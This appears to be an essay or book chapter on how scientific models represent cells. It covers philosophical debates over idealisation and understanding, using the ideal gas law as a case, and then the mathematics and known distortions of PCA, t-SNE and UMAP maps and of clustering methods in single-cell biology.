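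Wilkenfeld also explains why people confuse the two dimensions. We tend to assume that something good in one way is also good in another. In one experiment, people rated a salad as tastier when the cook had arranged it to look like a Kandinsky painting. Wilkenfeld suggests that, similarly, an explanation seems more likely to be true when it is easy to think with. People could easily mistake a clear picture of cells for an accurate one for this reason.

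The philosopher Andreas Søndergaard rejects the two dimensions, arguing that accuracy reduces to usability, which would make for a simpler theory. Hubert and Malfatti's *Towards Ideal Understanding* lists representational accuracy and intelligibility separately among five necessary conditions for understanding something as well as possible. The dispute has limited practical importance because, even if accuracy is only a kind of usability, biologists still have to test a description separately for each use.

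### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Wilkenfeld does not explain what makes a representation accurate. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a test for models of mechanisms, mainly with neuroscience in mind. The variables in an explanatory model should correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among the variables should correspond to causal relations among those parts. A model can fail this test even if it fits every measurement.

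The composite variables in single-cell analysis usually fail the standard of mechanistic accuracy, or at least nobody has shown that they meet it. Each one may track a cell's maturity, its size, the day the laboratory processed it, or some mixture of the three. If a biologist shows that a variable tracks the activity of a particular protein, and that changing the protein changes gene expression as the model predicts, she has begun to map that variable to a part of the cell's mechanism.

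Critics took Kaplan and Craver to be asking for as much detail as possible. Craver and Kaplan answered that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast one wants to explain. Suppose a doctor wants to know why a patient's red blood cells become sickle-shaped when oxygen is low but not when it is high. It matters that the patient's altered haemoglobin molecules stick together after giving up their oxygen, but not whether a red cell contains roughly 270 million of them or 260 million. If the doctor wanted to know why one patient's cells sickle faster than another's, the concentration of haemoglobin would become relevant.

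More detail does not always make a model better, but more relevant detail does, other things being equal. Often, though, relevant detail also makes the model harder to reason with. A diagram of forty interacting proteins can describe a mechanism better than a diagram of five, yet leave a biologist less able to predict what the mechanism will do. She may reasonably use the small diagram to reason about the mechanism and the large one to check her conclusions.

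*Models Don't Decompose That Way* makes a more basic objection. It argues that our best models typically don't divide into parts that represent the world accurately and parts that distort it harmlessly, though many philosophers, including those who write about mechanisms, assume that models do. The distortions run through the whole model, and scientists justify them by the mathematical techniques they make possible. If so, checking a model variable by variable may not be feasible, but one can sometimes still check the whole model by intervening on the system and comparing the result with the model's prediction.

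### Leaving out and saying something false

Abstraction leaves a detail out of a model, which need not make the model false, whereas idealisation deliberately puts in something false. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, defines idealisations as assumptions that scientists make without regard for whether they are true, and often know to be false. On Dellsén's measures, a modeller who abstracts gives up comprehensiveness for accuracy, and one who idealises gives up accuracy for comprehensiveness.

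With cell types, it is easy to slip from abstraction into idealisation. Averaging each gene's activity across a cluster leaves out the differences between the cells, which is abstraction. A researcher simulating an infection idealises if she treats all the cells in the cluster as identical while knowing that they aren't. If she comes to believe that they are identical, she is mistaken. All three cases could use the same ten rows of averages, so nobody can tell which it is from the numbers alone.

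Whether an idealisation is acceptable depends on its purpose. Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large, which removes genetic drift, or chance changes in how common a gene is. Potochnik accepts this when the aim is to show what natural selection contributed to a trait, even if drift also had some effect. The same assumption would be absurd in a study of drift. On her view, a false assumption is acceptable when its distance from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the representation and what the representation is for.

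### Can a falsehood help anyone understand?

Philosophers call understanding factive if what a person grasps must be true, at least in its central claims. Michael Strevens holds that to understand a phenomenon scientifically is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa, whose *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* concerns the understanding characteristic of good explanations, has likewise tied understanding to a true belief that one thing correctly explains another. Catherine Elgin and Potochnik, however, hold that some falsehoods contribute directly to understanding. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, goes further and separates understanding from truth, since he takes it to be a skill and not a kind of knowledge.

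Both sides claim the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, follow its derivation to find exactly where the falsehood enters. Physicists start from a sum over all the states the gas can be in, each with its energy E:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

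They then assume that the particles do not interact. The energy of the gas is then just the sum of the particles' separate energies, so Z splits into N equal factors. The number of states open to one particle grows in proportion to the volume, which gives

Z = V^N f(T)^N / N!

where f(T) depends only on temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with V. The only part of ln Z that involves V is N ln V, which changes at the rate N/V, so P = NkT/V, and the law follows.

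Real gas particles must interact, because otherwise the gas could not settle into the equilibrium in which it has a definite temperature and pressure. Yet the derivation cannot get past its first line without the false assumption that they don't interact.

Doyle and colleagues argue that this is a case of non-factive understanding. Their definition requires that the assumption is false, that it provides understanding, and that dropping it or replacing it with something more accurate would not provide better understanding. The last condition excludes false assumptions that are only steps toward better ones. Copernicus's false assumption that planets move in circles gave him some understanding, but Kepler's ellipses gave more.

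One reply is that the assumption that gas particles do not interact is approximately true, as "it is 3 o'clock" is at 3:01. Doyle and colleagues answer that more than a few particles in a gas interact. But an approximation can concern the size of the interactions as well as how many particles interact. In a thin gas the particles are so far apart on average that their interactions contribute very little to the total energy, so treating that contribution as zero is a good approximation. I think this reply is better than Doyle and colleagues allow, although they are right that an approximate truth is still strictly false.

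Another reply is that physicists have better equations. The van der Waals equation,

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT,

includes the attraction between molecules (a) and the space they take up (b). For a mole of carbon dioxide at 25°C in 25 litres, it gives a pressure about 0.4 per cent below the ideal value. In half a litre, it gives a pressure about 20 per cent below. Doyle and colleagues object that this equation describes a different regularity and so cannot show that physicists understand the ideal gas law badly. They add that the assumption of no interactions remains productive elsewhere. Physicists who treat liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting particles, which it plainly isn't, predict that it will change its state at about 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. It becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 degrees. The number is off by about half, but the idealised model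 does predict the change.

A more serious challenge comes from the virial expansion, which physicists can make as precise as they like:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here B covers interactions between pairs of molecules, C between triplets, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large and every term after the 1 nearly vanishes, leaving the ideal gas law. Someone who follows this derivation learns why the false assumption works and when it will stop working. Doyle and colleagues reply that the derivation needs an idealisation of its own, in which the volume and the number of particles both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. They also think the simple derivation is easier to calculate with and shows more vividly that interactions do not matter, and they conclude that neither derivation gives better understanding overall.

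That verdict depends on the purpose. The false assumption is at least as good for seeing at a glance how pressure depends on temperature, but the virial expansion is clearly better for deciding whether to trust the law in a particular gas cylinder.

Strevens keeps understanding factive in another way. On his account, an idealisation distorts only factors that make no difference to what one is explaining, so the assumption that gas molecules don't interact in effect conveys the truth that their interactions are irrelevant here. Potochnik denies that idealisations always work this way, since biologists assume infinite populations even when drift did make some difference. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, points out that the law is exactly true of a gas of non-interacting point masses. On that reading the law isn't false, but this doesn't show how closely any real gas resembles such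 a gas.

Except for De Regt, the two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Khalifa co-wrote *Non-Factive Understanding*, which concludes that the benefits of the false assumption consist in true beliefs, for example about which factors are irrelevant. Elgin also requires that a useful falsehood depart only negligibly from the truth.

Even if false idealisations can give understanding, biologists cannot defend a doubtful boundary between two cell types simply by calling it an idealisation. Physicists who use the ideal gas model know that gas particles interact, roughly how strongly, and at what density the interactions begin to matter. Biologists who find a new cluster often don't know whether its boundary is real, or which of their conclusions would change if it weren't.

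## Two-dimensional maps of cells: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists often first notice a possible new cell type as a separate cluster of dots on a two-dimensional map. Most of these maps are made with principal component analysis (PCA, introduced in 1901), t-SNE (2008) or UMAP (2018). In the usual single-cell workflow, PCA reduces the table to a few dozen variables, and t-SNE or UMAP then reduces those to two. Each method seeks the arrangement that minimizes its own measure of error, and much of the maps' inaccuracy comes from what that measure leaves out.

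### Principal component analysis

Think of each cell as a point in a space with one axis per gene and the average cell at the origin. PCA finds the direction along which the cells are most spread out. Let w be a list of weights, one per gene, whose squares sum to 1. A cell with gene activities x then gets the score w·x, a weighted sum of its activities, and the variance of the scores is

wᵀCw

where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each gene varies and how strongly each pair of genes varies together. The w that gives the largest variance is the first principal component. The second gives the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These variances, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the eigenvalues of C. A map of the first two scores keeps

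(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)

of the total variance of p genes.

The plane that keeps the most variance also has the smallest reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between a cell and its projection onto the plane. By Pythagoras's theorem, a cell's squared distance from the origin is the sum of the squared lengths of two parts of its position, one in the plane and one perpendicular to it. This sum is the same for every plane, so increasing the first part's share reduces the second's. If genes A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the single score (A + B)/√2 keeps 90 per cent of the variance.

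A small group of cells adds little variance, even if it is distinctive. If a group makes up a fraction f of the cells, and its average lies a distance D from the average of the rest, the separation adds f(1 − f)D² to the variance. For a type that makes up half of 10,000 blood cells, this is 0.25D². For a type with twelve cells it is about 0.0012D², roughly 200 times less, so those twelve cells may appear in the middle of a larger group on a PCA map.

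The share of variance that two components keep differs greatly between kinds of data. In the examples in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), it was 49 per cent for 23,800 mouse brain cells and 5.8 per cent for 3,450 human genomes. The brain-cell figure somewhat overstates how much of the original variance the map keeps, because preprocessing had already reduced the genes to 50 components.

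PCA maps are easy to interpret because each axis is a weighted sum of gene expression levels, and anyone can look up the weights. Projecting cells onto a plane never moves two of them further apart, so groups that are separated on a PCA map are also separated in the data. But groups that overlap on the map may be far apart along a third component.

### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton designed t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to keep each point near its neighbours and to let large distances go. The program first turns distances into probabilities. For cell i, the probability of picking cell j as a neighbour is

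p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two cells and the sum runs over every cell k except i. The program chooses the width σᵢ separately for each cell, so that a quantity called the perplexity matches a number that the user sets, often 30. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours. If the probability were spread evenly over 30 cells, it would be exactly 30. Cells in crowded regions get a small σ and cells in sparse regions a large one, and this removes most of the information about how dense each region was. Averaging the two directions gives each pair one number, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, for n cells.

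The program then computes similar probabilities for the dots on the page, at positions y, but with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs. The t-SNE curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off slowly with distance. An earlier method, SNE, used exp(−d²) for dots a distance d apart. Two cells that should have half the maximum similarity sit 0.83 units apart under the SNE curve and 1 unit apart under the t-SNE curve. Two cells that should have a hundredth of the maximum sit 2.1 units apart under SNE and about 10 under t-SNE. Moderately different cells can therefore spread out, which relieves the crowding caused by squeezing many dimensions into two.

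Finally, the program moves the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

At each step, dot i moves in the direction

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

so it moves towards j if the pair is too far apart on the page and away from j if the pair is too close. As Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, explain, programs usually also multiply the attraction by a constant, typically 12, during the early steps. This helps clusters form.

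The divergence penalizes separating close neighbours much more than drawing dissimilar cells together. Suppose that a pair of close neighbours has a p of a, but the map draws them so far apart that q is only a/100. The pair adds a·log 100, or 4.6a, to the total. If instead two dissimilar cells have a p of a/100 and the map draws them close together, with a q of a, the pair adds −0.046a, which slightly lowers the total. This mistake still carries a small, indirect penalty, because all the q values sum to 1 and this pair's share has to come from other pairs. t-SNE therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together but does little to place clusters at the right distance from one another.

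### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), by Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville, starts from a nearest-neighbour graph, with 15 neighbours per cell by default. The link from cell i to its neighbour j gets the weight

w(j|i) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the distance between the cells and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses σᵢ so that the weights of i's k links add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The two directions combine into

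wᵢⱼ = w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i)·w(i|j)

which is the chance that at least one of two independent links exists, if each weight is a probability. Pairs with no link in either direction get a weight of 0.

For the dots on the page, UMAP uses the similarity vᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ). The constants a and b depend on how tightly the user allows dots to pack, and with a = b = 1 this is t-SNE's curve before dividing by the sum. The layout should minimise

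Σ [ wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ / vᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log((1 − wᵢⱼ) / (1 − vᵢⱼ)) ]

The first term pulls linked cells together and the second pushes unlinked cells apart. As written, this objective penalizes placing unlinked cells close together more directly than t-SNE's does. But instead of summing the second term over all pairs, the program picks a few other cells at random for each link and pushes those away, which makes the repulsion much weaker than in the formula. De Bodt and colleagues describe UMAP and t-SNE as two points on one spectrum of attraction and repulsion, with UMAP's stronger attraction producing more compact clusters. They regard other differences, such as how UMAP weights links, as unimportant.

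Because UMAP rescales distances around each cell, the size of an island is a poor guide to how varied its cells are. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) ran UMAP on two simulated groups of 500 points, one ten times as spread out as the other. The map showed two islands of similar size and density. Their measurements on 2,683 blood cells suggest that UMAP had merged two subsets of monocytes, a kind of white blood cell, by stretching one and compressing the other.

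### What a plane cannot hold

Better programming cannot remove all of these errors. Three points on a page can all be the same distance apart, but four cannot, because some three of any four points in a plane form an angle of at least 90°. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more. If the points of this wide angle are A, B and C, with B at the vertex, then AC² ≥ AB² + BC², so AC is at least √2, or about 1.41, times the shorter of AB and BC. A square reaches this minimum, because its diagonals are √2 times its sides.

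The problem grows with the number of points. In a supplement to *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) prove that among n points in a plane, the largest distance is at least √((n − 2)/2) times the smallest. A map of 20 equidistant cells must therefore show some pair at least three times as far apart as another, and a map of 10,000 must show some pair at least 70 times as far apart. Most cells aren't equidistant, but Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight nearly equidistant cells in one set of mouse embryo cells. Some of these groups were tight and others widely spaced, but both kinds had the same scatter on the UMAP map.

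Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that 1,842 dimensions are enough to represent any 10,000 points with an error of at most 20 per cent. They present this number as the minimum for 10,000 cells, but the lemma does not show that fewer would fail. Some sets of points do need a number of that order, though a table of cells may need far fewer because thousands of its genes rise and fall together. The tests on real cells are therefore better evidence of how much the maps distort the data.

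t-SNE and UMAP only try to keep neighbours together, but Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that even this is usually impossible. They count a neighbour graph as preserved if, for some radius r, all linked points lie less than r apart and all unlinked points lie at least αr apart, so a smaller α makes the test easier. For any fixed α, however small, the number of dimensions required for nearly all graphs grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points.

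A simple case is a hub, a cell linked to many cells that are not linked to one another. When α = 1, at most five dots on a page can lie within r of the hub and at least r from each other, because any two must form an angle of more than 60° at the hub. *Differential rank preservation manifold learning* (2026) gives a similar limit for nearest neighbours, showing that a point in a plane can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 7k others. If a cell is among the 20 nearest neighbours of 1,000 cells in the gene table, every flat map loses at least 860 of those links.

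It is less clear how far this applies to cells, because "nearly all graphs" are random, whereas cells form groups and gradual sequences. Snoeck and colleagues note that chains, rings and separate groups whose members all link to one another fit easily into few dimensions. They find the same logarithmic growth in random graphs with built-in clusters, but the links inside each cluster are still random. Their results prove that a flat map can't be trusted to preserve neighbours in general, but don't establish how many it loses for a given sample of blood.

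### The elephant

Chari and Pachter measured this loss on real cells. They took the logged counts of the 2,000 most variable genes as the reference and mapped mouse brain cells, mouse embryos and cultured cells in the usual way, with PCA followed by t-SNE or UMAP. For each cell, they listed its 30 nearest neighbours in the reference and its 30 nearest on the map. They compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all the listed cells that appear on both lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, and a distance of 0.7 means that the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. The distance was generally greater for larger data sets. Many of the original neighbours had already been lost in the PCA step, which reduced the data to 50 components.

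They next tested whole cell types. For each type, they ranked the other types by average distance, once in the gene table and once on the map, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were no higher than 0.4. At 0.4, the map puts 70 per cent of pairs in the same order as the gene table, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

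The best-known part of the paper is an elephant. Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, which they named Picasso, to squeeze each cell's row into two numbers and rebuild the row from them. They also gave it a second goal. Each cell was matched to its own point on the outline of an elephant, and the network had to minimise

L = f·L(shape) + (1 − f)·L(reconstruction)

where the first part measures how far the dots lie from their points on the outline, the second measures how badly the network rebuilds the rows, and f sets the balance. They then scored the elephant, t-SNE, UMAP and a two-component PCA map on three data sets, asking how well distances between types, and the spread within types, correlated with those in the gene table. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first measure and better on the second. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps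 are largely arbitrary and that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced Chari and Pachter's elephant scores but objected that both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and groups on the same three data sets. One, nearest-neighbour accuracy, is how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map correctly predict its type. It was above 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP in every data set and below 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Another, neighbour recall, is the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the gene table that are still among its ten nearest on the map. It was above 15 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5 per cent for PCA and the elephant, but no method reached 40 per cent.

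Even the low recall scores are far better than chance, since randomly placing about 6,000 cells would keep about 0.2 per cent of the neighbours. So Lause and colleagues are right that t-SNE and UMAP maps are less arbitrary than the elephant.

A map can easily have high accuracy and low recall. With ten types of 1,000 cells each, a map could place each type in its own separate cluster but shuffle the cells at random inside it. Its accuracy would be 100 per cent and its recall about 1 per cent. It would reliably show which type a cell belongs to, but not which cells within a type resemble each other. Real maps are better than this, but someone who sees a gradient or a bulge inside a cluster is relying on the arrangement of cells within a type, which recall measures.

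The accuracy scores also depend on the type labels, which researchers in the original studies had derived by clustering. Standard packages use the same nearest-neighbour graph to cluster cells and to draw the map, as Chari and Pachter point out, so some of the agreement between labels and islands may come from the shared graph. Lause and colleagues raised this worry themselves. To address it, they simulated a data set whose true classes they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes. This is good evidence that these maps can find separate types where they exist, but it does not show what the maps do to cells that vary continuously, because the simulation contained only separate classes. In one of Chari and Pachter's tests, UMAP broke a continuous rolled-up sheet of points into islands under some settings.

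The two sides agree more about practice than the elephant example suggests. Both hold that these maps distort distances and that researchers should not use them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps for forming hypotheses about clusters, outliers and errors in the data, as long as researchers then check those hypotheses against the original table. Chari and Pachter would rather replace the maps with plots made for a specific question, such as one showing the activity of the genes that separate two clusters.

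Researchers still dispute which measure is fair. In *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, Takaeda (2026) argues that recall favours t-SNE and UMAP because they optimise neighbour lists directly. Recall also gives each point a different radius, and it counts the tenth neighbour fully and the eleventh not at all, even if the two are almost equally far away. Takaeda instead scored how well maps rank all distances below one fixed radius. DREAMS, a hybrid that adds to t-SNE a pull towards the PCA map, did best on this score on all five simulated data sets, while t-SNE and UMAP did best on recall. Takaeda's company sells one of the eight methods, so the ranking should be treated with caution. Distance correlations like those in the elephant test can also mislead. In the same benchmark, one map correlated well with the true distances overall but had shrunk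 its tightest cluster about 93-fold.

### Islands that were barely there

Neither side in this dispute settled whether a clear gap on a map implies a clear gap in the data. For t-SNE, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that it does not. Their proof turns on what happens if one adds the same constant c to every squared distance. The top of the fraction for p(j|i) becomes

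exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + c) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−c / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−c/2σᵢ²), so it cancels. The probabilities therefore do not change, and neither does the set of possible maps.

Suppose that points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 2 units apart. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance changes these distances to √1,001 (31.64) and √1,004 (31.69). Points in different groups are now only 0.15 per cent further apart than points in the same group, yet t-SNE draws the same islands. The silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster separation, compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means complete separation and 0 means none. In this example it falls from 0.5 to 0.0015. Bergam and colleagues prove that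 a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score above 0.

They also tried this on 2,638 real blood cells. They built an "impostor" data set with much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE map looked essentially the same as the original's. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both data sets, but in different positions. The impostor kept all pairs of cells in the same order of distance, so each cell had the same neighbours. The maps grouped the cells correctly but did not show how weak the impostor's clusters were.

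This insensitivity has an advantage. If the measurement of each gene contains independent random noise of the same size, the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect subtracts it. This may be why Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the gene table. They took it as a sign that distances across thousands of genes are unreliable. The proof is also consistent with the maps exaggerating the separation. Both may be true, and the map looks the same whether the added constant is noise or real variation between individual cells. Running PCA first, as biologists do, removes some noise and makes the subtraction inexact, but in simulations with PCA, Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from data sets with very different cluster strengths.

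The worst case is data in which all distances are nearly equal. Li and Mossel prove that for exactly equidistant points the best possible t-SNE map puts every dot in the same spot. The p values are then all equal, as are the q values of coinciding dots, so the divergence is zero. They prove nearly the same for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. Actual programs rarely reach that map, because they stop at a good arrangement near where they started, and which arrangement that is can depend on tiny details. Bergam and colleagues show that arbitrarily small changes to the distances between equidistant points can produce any map that t-SNE can draw, and they got strikingly different maps with changes of no more than about 1 per cent.

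t-SNE also handles outliers badly. Once it has converged on a map of many points, a lone dot can lie no further from the rest than about 3.3 times their width, however extreme it was in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions in with the honest ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. A single added point can also badly distort a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one more at the overall average. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the t-SNE map no longer showed two separate groups. Adding a single point changed UMAP maps much less.

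When a biologist finds a small island beside the familiar cell types, these results suggest measuring the gap between them in the gene table or the PCA components, where distances are meaningful. The island still deserves attention because its cells are probably more similar to one another than to the surrounding cells.

### Microscopes and maps

De Bodt and colleagues wrote their review after a March 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The 21 authors include Dmitry Kobak, who co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, and Leland McInnes, who co-invented UMAP, so both have a stake in the question. They tested six methods on text, cells and human genomes. t-SNE scored highest on local structure, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, scored highest on overall layout.

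The review distinguishes two uses of embeddings. When researchers explore data, an embedding works like a microscope or telescope, because it lets them see things they were not looking for. Its authors found clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts this way, for example. They also recommend embeddings for catching errors such as duplicate samples, wrong labels and differences between batches. When researchers present results, an embedding works more like a map. It gives readers an overview of the data and lets them look for structure that the paper does not mention, which few readers would download the data to do.

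The microscope comparison suits finding groups better than finding outliers. The review lists outliers among what an embedding makes immediately apparent, but Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE hides the most extreme ones. Someone checking data for errors would do well to look at a PCA map too. The review also warns that a visual impression can mislead and is hard to overcome once formed. In its example from human genetics, t-SNE or UMAP may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two.

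The comparison with a map has a different weakness. Every flat map of the Earth distorts it, but cartographers can calculate the distortion at each place and sometimes draw small ellipses to show it. Sankaran and colleagues have adapted those ellipses to embeddings of cells. The ellipse at each dot estimates how much the method has stretched or squeezed the data there, and in which direction. On their UMAP map of blood cells, the ellipses differ systematically between cell types, so no single scale bar would be right for the whole map.

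## Sorting cells into types

A flat map still gives every cell its own position, whereas a category gives it only a name that it shares with hundreds or thousands of other cells. To sort cells into categories, biologists usually run a clustering algorithm on the composite variables, or on the nearest-neighbour graph built from them, and then work out what kind of cell each cluster contains.

### k-means, Louvain and Leiden

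The user of k-means first chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres, often at random, and assigns each cell to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its cells, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the position of cell i and μ(i) is the centre of its group. According to *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, the right k is usually unknown, and analysts set it by rule of thumb.

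This sum gives rare types little weight. Suppose 12 of 10,000 cells are of a rare type, the rest form one bell-shaped cloud, and k is 2. Cutting the cloud in half lowers the sum by about 6,400σ², where σ is the cloud's standard deviation along its widest direction. Separating the rare cells lowers it by 12D², where D is their distance from the cloud's centre. Unless D is more than about 23σ, splitting the common type in two gives k-means a lower sum than separating the rare cells.

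Most single-cell packages instead look for groups in the nearest-neighbour graph, using algorithms named after the universities of Louvain and Leiden. Both usually maximise a score called modularity:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − γ (K_c/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the graph, L_c is the number of links inside group c, and K_c is the number of link-ends at its cells. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The user sets γ, the resolution parameter. When γ is 1, the second term is the share expected if the links were redrawn at random and every cell kept its number of links.

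If six cells form two triangles joined by one link, there are seven links in total, and each triangle has three internal links and seven link-ends. With γ = 1, a single group of six scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the two triangles score 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36, so the algorithm should return two groups. The best grouping can change at other values of γ.

| Resolution γ | Grouping with the highest score |
|---|---|
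| Below 0.29 | One group of six cells |
| 0.29 to 2.33 | The two triangles |
| 2.33 to 3.5 | Two pairs, and the two joined corner cells on their own |
| Above 3.5 | Six single cells |

The graph is the same in every row. The two triangles score highest over a wide range of γ, which is some reason to prefer them, but a graph of real cells may have only short ranges like this, or none.

The score also depends on the size of the whole graph. Merging two groups joined by a single link raises Q whenever K₁K₂ is less than 2m/γ. The blood graph has 200,000 links, so 2m is 400,000. Two rare types of 12 cells each, with 40 link-ends per cell, have K₁K₂ = 480 × 480 = 230,400. At γ = 1, merging them therefore raises Q if a single link joins them, however distinct the types are.

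Checking every possible grouping of 10,000 cells is infeasible, so the Louvain algorithm searches step by step. Each cell starts as its own group. The algorithm moves cells one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises the score most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that a cell linking two halves of a group may move elsewhere, leaving the halves in one group with no link between them. In their tests on large networks, from sources such as Amazon and the film database IMDb, up to 25 per cent of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm looks for well-connected parts inside each group before merging anything, and they prove that its groups are always connected. This doesn't show that the boundaries between groups are real,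 because a smooth sequence from immature to mature cells is connected all the way along.

### How much a label can hold

A label that picks one of 20 cell types carries at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, and only if the types are equally common. If half the cells belong to one type and the other 19 types share the rest equally, the average falls to about 3.1 bits. Just listing which 2,152 of 20,000 genes were detected in a typical blood cell takes about 10,000 bits, using a code that treats all genes alike.

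A cell's type label leaves out almost everything measured about that cell, and the label's usefulness depends on what biologists already know about the type.

### From cluster to name

To name a cluster, an analyst tests each gene for a difference in activity between that cluster and the other cells, then compares the genes with the largest or most significant differences with marker genes, which earlier work has tied to known cell types. In *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*, DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2024) found 506 genes whose activity differed between two clusters of cells from mouse limb muscle. *Myf5* and *Des*, known markers of satellite cells, the stem cells that repair muscle, were more active in the first cluster. *Col1a1* and *Pdgfra*, which mark mesenchymal stem cells, were more active in the second.

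The name "satellite cell" adds a good deal that is not in the table of RNA counts. The counts don't show that a cell will divide and repair a torn muscle; biologists learned that by injuring muscles and transplanting cells. Someone who finds a similar cell in another mouse can now make a sensible guess about what it would do after an injury, and an experiment could prove the guess wrong. Biologists have no such basis for guessing what the cells in an unfamiliar cluster do. For example, neuroscientists call one group of mouse neurons "Vip Mybpc1_2", after two genes and a serial number, and the name indicates little more than the group's place in a classification.

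Choosing the genes is also difficult, since few genes are active in only one type. *RECOMBINE identifies recurrent composite markers of cell types and states* (2026) presents an algorithm for this, but still describes finding sets of markers that both define and distinguish cell types as a major challenge.

Known types also shape the clusters before anyone names the clusters. *A rat liver cell atlas reveals intrahepatic myeloid heterogeneity* set the clustering resolution by hand, guided by known cell annotations, at values from 0.4 to 2.5 for different parts of the data. This is reasonable practice, but if an analyst tunes the resolution until the familiar types appear, their appearance is no longer evidence that the method works.

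### 5,322 clusters in a mouse brain

The largest classifications have thousands of groups. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) measured RNA in about 7 million cells from the adult mouse brain and kept about 4 million after quality checks. They sorted these into groups at four nested levels.

| Level | Groups | Of which neurons | Most bits a label can carry |
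|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 34 | 29 | 5.1 |
| Subclass | 338 | 315 | 8.4 |
| Supertype | 1,201 | 1,156 | 10.2 |
| Cluster | 5,322 | 5,205 | 12.4 |

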